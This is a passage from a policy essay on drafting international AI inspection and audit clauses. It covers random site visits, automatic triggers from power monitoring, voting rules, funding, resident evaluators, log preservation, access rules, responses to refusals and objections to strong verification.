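To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access to it through its programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It must first consult a board of member-state representatives, but it does not need the board's approval. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This arrangement is close to an inspectorate that can start an inspection itself, without an accusation from any government.

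The power covers models that companies offer in the EU, but not AI that governments use solely for military or national security purposes. It gives the Commission access to a model, but not to the data centre where the developer trained it. Companies with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply with the Act. The Commission could not use its enforcement powers before August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how readily it will demand information or carry out evaluations.

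The Illinois audits will be annual, so, like ICAO's early aviation audits, they won't require officials to suspect a problem first. But the first ones are not due until 2028, and a state law cannot give foreign governments the right to inspect American companies.

Other American commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. If a company dismissed its auditor, the likely consequence would be damage to its reputation.

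Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed closer outside scrutiny in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Like the resident inspectors at Votkinsk, evaluators who work inside a company could follow its projects over time and notice changes that a short visit would miss. But a treaty protected the Votkinsk inspectors' place at the factory. An AI company can restrict what its evaluators see or ask them to leave, unless a binding contract or a law requires it to keep them.

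The United States and China have agreed only to talk. On 25 September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. These arrangements give neither country the right to enter the other's data centres, test its models or read its companies' records. The 1988 agreement under which Washington and Moscow warn each other of missile launches is a closer precedent than New START because it also provides information without inspections.

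## Drafting AI inspection and audit clauses that will be used

No country has yet agreed to let another inspect its AI data centres, so drafters can still choose how such a clause would work. Older inspection rights stalled at a few points, and different wording might have helped at each. The table matches each failure with a drafting choice and that choice's main drawback.

| Where older rights stalled | Drafting choice | Main cost |
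|---|---|---|
| No government wanted to make the accusation | Scheduled visits, random draws and automatic triggers | Many visits to innocent sites |
| A political body could block the request | An inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it | A powerful state can push through a bad request |
| Money and staff were not ready | A prepaid fund and resident teams | Spending continues in quiet years |
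| The host had days to remove evidence | Deadlines in hours, and logs that operators must keep | A larger store of secrets to protect |
| Host and inspectors argued about access at the site | Access rules that both sides write and rehearse beforehand | The host learns what inspectors will not see |
| Nobody had agreed what should follow a refusal | A recorded finding and fixed first responses | Less room for diplomacy |

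### Scheduled visits and random draws

If the treaty itself requires inspections, no government has to accuse another to start one. Suppose an agreement's members declare 40 large AI data centres, and inspectors visit ten, chosen at random, each year. Each site has a 75% chance of not being chosen in a given year, so it has about a 42% chance of going three years without a visit. Visiting 20 sites a year would cut that to 12.5%, but inspectors would have to make 60 visits over three years instead of 30.

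A fixed rota of ten sites a year would reach all 40 within four years, but an operator would know after each visit that the next was at least three years away. If the ten were instead drawn at random from all 40 every year, a site inspected one year could be drawn again the next. To prevent either side from manipulating the draw, each could seal a number in advance, and they would then open the two numbers together and use the sum to select the sites.

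Inspectors could also concentrate on the biggest data centres. If they visited the five largest every year and five of the other 35 at random, each smaller site would have a 63% chance of going three years without a visit. This makes sense if only the largest sites can carry out a banned training run, but if smaller sites can too, a violator would know to use one of those.

Random visits are unlikely to catch a short violation while it is happening. If an operator used one site for a banned three-month run, and inspectors spread their ten visits evenly over the year, the chance of a visit during the run would be about 6%. If operators had to keep reliable logs for three years, inspectors could still find evidence after the run ended, and the chance that they would visit the site within those three years would be 58%.

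Governments could start such visits soon. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests having inspectors count chips, look for tampering and audit security under an arrangement like the START treaties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it needs many staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Nearly all these visits would find nothing, and governments might come to see them as a waste of money. New START allowed each side to inspect but did not oblige it to. An AI treaty could instead say that the inspectorate "shall" make ten visits a year. A host could still refuse entry, but members would have to decide openly to end the visits rather than let them lapse unnoticed.

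### Automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to start a challenge inspection automatically. Whether this is practical depends on how often innocent activity sets off the trigger. If each of the 40 sites has a 1% chance of a false alarm each month, the inspectorate can expect about five false alarms a year (40 × 12 × 0.01 = 4.8), which it could probably investigate.

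Most alarms would still be false. If one violation happened each year and the trigger had a 90% chance of catching it, about one alarm in six would be genuine. If a violation happened only once in ten years, about one in 50 would be. An alarm would therefore be weak evidence of guilt, which protects the host's reputation. But inspectors who keep finding nothing may stop taking alarms seriously.

A false-alarm percentage means little without the length of the observation it applies to. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated using a power meter to detect the regular rhythm of a training run. They used a false-alarm rate of 1% for five-minute observations and 0.1% for day-long ones. The table applies those rates to 40 sites with one meter each, monitored all year.

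| False-alarm rate at each site | False alarms a year at 40 sites |
|---|---|
| 1% per five minutes | About 42,000 |
| 0.1% per day | About 15 |
| 1% per month | About 5 |

A treaty should therefore limit the number of false alarms per site per year rather than set a percentage. The actual number of false alarms could differ from the calculated one, because Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data and other equipment with a similar power cycle can set off their detector.

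Waiting for repeated signs can reduce false alarms. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), the monitor raises an alarm only when it flags three of five consecutive measurement windows. If each window had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, three or more would be falsely flagged in only about one in 100,000 sets of five windows. The improvement would be smaller in practice because one unusual but innocent job can affect several windows in a row.

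An alarm could also lead to a question to the operator before a visit. The operator might have 24 hours to show which declared job caused the alarm, and inspectors would travel only if the records did not explain it. If records cleared up four out of five false alarms, about one unnecessary visit a year would remain. The treaty should also count a meter that stops reporting as an alarm, or an operator could avoid inspection by unplugging it.

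Some people will object to letting software decide when one country inspects another. In an article on biological weapons, Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that AI should support the people who judge compliance and never act as an automated arbiter. An automatic trigger can meet that standard if it only starts an inspection and inspectors judge what they find. Governments would still argue about how sensitive to make the trigger, but they would do so before anyone knew whose data centre would be inspected next.

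### Undeclared sites and the power to block

Random draws and power meters can cover only declared data centres, so the treaty also needs a right to inspect undeclared places.

Inspectors would first need to know where to look. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for controlling AI chips and finds substantial overlap. Six would use satellites to find hidden facilities, and five would protect whistleblowers. It also discusses whether such measures would keep working as the amount of computing that matters shrinks and more groups can obtain it. Baker and colleagues warn that underwater or very secure data centres would be hard to find with several detection methods. They suggest combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites, and checking the design of declared data centres for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

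A treaty could make satellite monitoring easier by forbidding members to interfere with it. Such a clause doesn't require inspectors or require one member to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten of these clauses in the Uppsala data, along with seven bans on deliberate concealment, all in two-party treaties. But Scher and colleagues point out that the test-ban treaty, which many states have signed, contains similar language on interference.

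A tip leads to an inspection only if someone requests one. The IAEA has hardly used its power to request special inspections, so a small quota for each member state might work better. Each member could inspect, say, two undeclared places a year in another member's territory without giving a reason. Other governments would then expect such visits, and a request would reveal less about what the requesting state knew.

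A quota of this kind would alarm armed forces, because a rival could use it to look inside a sensitive base. Drafters could reduce this risk by keeping the quota small and letting the host shield unrelated equipment. For requests beyond the quota, the treaty could let an inspection go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. Suppose a council has nine members, none with a stake in the dispute. Four want an inspection, three oppose it and two abstain. The request would fail if approval required consensus or five votes in favour, but the inspection would go ahead if stopping it required seven votes.

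The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires consensus to approve an inspection. Article X of another version, on the website for the 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only a majority. The difference would matter on a council of nine, but if the United States and China were the only members, a majority would require both votes, so either could block an inspection under both versions. Excluding the suspected country from the vote would leave its accuser to decide alone. No voting rule solves this problem for a two-member council, so an agreement between the two countries would do better to rely on inspection quotas, as New START did.

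China might well reject a stop vote, since it would not sign the test ban without an approval vote. A possible compromise is to adapt Australia's proposal from the test ban negotiations. Inspections based on the treaty's own sensors would be subject to a stop vote, while those based only on one country's intelligence would need an approval vote.

### Money and resident teams

An inspection request should never be delayed for lack of money. Members could pay in advance into a fund that the inspectorate can spend only on inspections, through an annual charge on each declared chip. An H100 cost about $31,000 at the 2025 prices in the MIRI draft, so a charge of $100 a year would be about 0.3% of the purchase price. If members declared a million such chips, the fund would receive $100 million a year. The countries with the most chips would pay the most, though the charge would also give them a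 reason to declare fewer.

Resident teams avoid most travel and can follow work as it develops. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests shortly before a model's release could not have caught the problem behind July's attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, likewise recommends continuous assessment inside companies.

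Some American industries already have inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and that slaughterhouses may not operate unless government inspectors are present. By contrast, Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but current rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside an AI company, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

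Resident teams are expensive. A team of six at each of 40 sites would require 240 inspectors, more than twice the roughly 100 that Andersson Sundén and colleagues count at the OPCW. Reserving resident teams for the few largest sites and using random visits elsewhere would cost less. Inspectors who stay for years may also become too friendly with their hosts, so the inspectorate should move them between sites. Unlike the OPCW's limit on length of service, rotation would let the inspectorate keep its experienced staff.

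Money can bias inspectors too. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should not accept payment that depends on their findings and that AI companies should not own or govern them. A treaty fund could meet both conditions more easily than a contract between an evaluator and the company that pays it.

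### Deadlines and preserved logs

Operators can delete files in minutes, so inspection deadlines measured in hours help only if operators have to preserve evidence before anyone gives notice. An agreement could require them to keep a sealed record of each computing job for three years and, as soon as an inspection is requested, forbid them to delete anything at the site.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes one way to check such records. Devices on the network would record data passing between machines, and verifiers would later re-run jobs to check that the operator had described them correctly. Both countries would supply computers they trusted and compare the results confidentially. The system is meant to be quick to install in existing data centres, but so far it is a proposal in a working paper.

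Missing records should count against the operator, because otherwise the operator would gain by destroying them. But machines fail, so the treaty would have to tolerate some gaps, and even small gaps add up. At a site with 10,000 H100s, leaving 1% of each month's chip time unexplained would allow about 2.6 × 10²³ operations. If the operator could pool those hours into one training run, the run would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in four months. The treaty should therefore limit the total unexplained chip time over a year or more, with a ceiling much lower than 1% for large sites.

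Even perfect logs may reveal a violation too late to stop it. Daley warns that a system which detects a banned run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He recommends checks during training and a rapid challenge process. Logs can still help governments decide whether to punish a violation afterward.

### Access that both sides have rehearsed

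OpenAI's first embedded assessors show why an agreement needs to define access precisely. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and in November the company announced that staff from four organisations would take part. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many AI safety researchers found the arrangement much narrower than the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

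OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The programme is also new, so it may improve. But the dispute is about what "employee-like" means, and a treaty could settle such questions in writing. For each type of site, it could list which records inspectors may read, whom they may interview without a manager present and how quickly the host must produce each item. AI Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators to disclose what access they had. Inspectors could do the same by listing in their reports every request that the host refused.

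Some sites will need special rules. The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at data centres that matter to national security. This might persuade armed forces to accept the treaty, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members could find it unfair. The host should at least have to prove in some other way that any machine shielded from inspection is not doing banned work.

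Daley suggests that the host should also be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Before the treaty took effect, both sides could test this in mock inspections, with a few participants trying to steal secrets and a few trying to hide a violation. The two sides would learn which rules protect secrets and which only obstruct inspectors.

Detailed rules can let a violator put its banned work wherever inspectors have agreed not to look. Inspectors should therefore be able to choose a few extra rooms and machines at random on the day of the inspection. The host could hide what is on a screen but could not exclude a machine from the random selection.

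### Responses to a refusal

If a host refuses entry, the inspectorate should record the refusal and inform every member without holding a vote. Daley recommends that governments agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated consequences, such as more intensive inspections and the suspension of reciprocal market access.

A treaty might give the host 24 hours to admit inspectors, with any refusal reported automatically. After three days, the operator would have to switch off its declared chips at the site. If the host still refused after two weeks, other members would stop selling it AI chips unless a large majority voted to continue sales. These measures would end when inspectors got in. The host should receive no other reward for opening the site, since North Korea and Iran both treated access they already owed as something to trade.

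The threat to stop chip sales would work best against countries that import most of their chips. It would have little effect on the United States, and its effect on China would shrink as China builds its own supply chain. If one of those two refused an inspection, the other would most likely respond by shutting out the refusing country's inspectors, which could quickly end all inspections. Automatic penalties also make it harder for a government to back down quietly. These are good reasons to start with small, reversible steps, but not to wait for a refusal before deciding how to respond.

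### Early use and public records

A government is more likely to use an inspection right in a crisis if it has already used it in ordinary times. According to Baker, all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. Nuclear safeguards began with research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones. Baker recommends that governments begin with an incomplete verification system for AI but give it the authority to expand.

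The treaty could require every member that hosts large data centres to receive one practice inspection in the first year. Participants in the 2002 chemical weapons workshop feared that a request made just for practice would look trivial. A compulsory exercise avoids this problem because no member has to claim a suspicion. The inspectors should follow the same deadlines and access rules as in a real challenge inspection, or they will learn little from the exercise.

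Some testing can begin before there is a treaty. An international group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the test ban's monitoring system. Daley cites this work as a precedent for joint testing before political agreement, but thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments focus on overseeing AI companies in the near term while preparing an international inspectorate. The United States and China agreed to a dialogue in September, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it would meet by November. The two countries could use it to plan a first joint exercise on equipment that neither considers secret.

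The inspectorate should also publish how often members use each right. An annual table could give the number of random visits, alarms, challenge requests and refusals, and the average time between notice and entry. Members would then notice within a few years if a right was unused. If no member had requested a challenge inspection in three years, the treaty could require another exercise and a meeting to discuss why.

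Demands for openness about AI risks are already growing. GovAI wants embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to keep a registry of serious AI security incidents and eventually make it public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Publishing details of each inspection could expose secrets or make hosts less cooperative. Publishing only the totals would carry much less risk and still show whether the inspection right was being used.

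### Objections to strong clauses

States may reject a treaty with automatic inspections. In November 2026 President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That month he and Xi Jinping reached an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after their talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

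The history of arms control gives some support to this pessimism. Wan and colleagues found that the treaties with the highest verification scores, led by START I at 58.69, owed them to political symmetry as well as to the danger of the weapons. Washington and Moscow each had the incentive and the ability to demand strong checks on the other. Treaties among many states had weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons. Wan and colleagues expect oversight of the most advanced AI to remain selective and less intrusive. Daley adds that a country that expects a lasting advantage from its AI lead has little reason to accept monitoring.

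Governments can change their minds about inspection. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up agreements for much of the Cold War, and the treaties of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other national means of verification, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts. Yet the Soviet Union accepted resident inspectors under the INF Treaty of 1987. A draft that looks unacceptable today may therefore be useful later, if someone has tested its methods by then.

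Inspections can also be used for spying. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that US agents had worked under cover on UN inspection teams in Iraq. The US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against the biological weapons protocol in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. Daley expects AI to make the problem worse, since better analysis can extract more secrets from the same monitoring data, including data collected years earlier. Governments may respond by sharing less, which would leave more doubt about compliance and lead the other side to demand more access.

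Limiting what information inspectors keep, and for how long, would reduce this risk but not remove it. New START shows that rivals can let each other count nuclear warheads without revealing their design. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors can check a secret AI training run as safely. Until someone does, visits to count chips are easier to defend than access to code or model weights.

A third objection is that monitoring gives power to those who do it. Under the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. Other members have no equivalent guarantee. Unequal terms like these can drive countries away from a treaty. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals. India refused to join, calling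 the treaty discriminatory, and built its own bomb.

An AI treaty could treat its members more equally than the nuclear treaty does. Inspected states could appeal to an independent panel, and every member could receive the main findings. Choosing data centres at random for inspection would also help, because most inspectors would then go to the countries with the most data centres. But if those countries exempt their military sites, they will recreate much of the nuclear treaty's inequality. They could also ignore an adverse finding, even if the procedures were fair.

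Finally, a weak clause that countries accept may be better than a strong one they reject. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a strong clause would catch 60% of violations and has a 10% chance of adoption, while a weak one would catch 20% and has a 50% chance. On average, proposing the strong clause would catch 6% of violations and proposing the weak one would catch 10%, not counting any violations they might deter.

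This argument is stronger if the weak clause can be strengthened later, as nuclear safeguards were. But the IAEA gained much of its wider access only after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret programme. The Biological Weapons Convention has had weak provisions since 1975, and its members have still not agreed on inspections. Drafters who accept a weak clause should therefore include a way to strengthen it, such as letting the technical body add new methods without a new treaty. If they must make concessions, they could reduce the number of visits or the depth of access, both of which members can increase later. Giving up inspections that start automatically would be riskier, because a government would then have to make an accusation before anyone could inspect.
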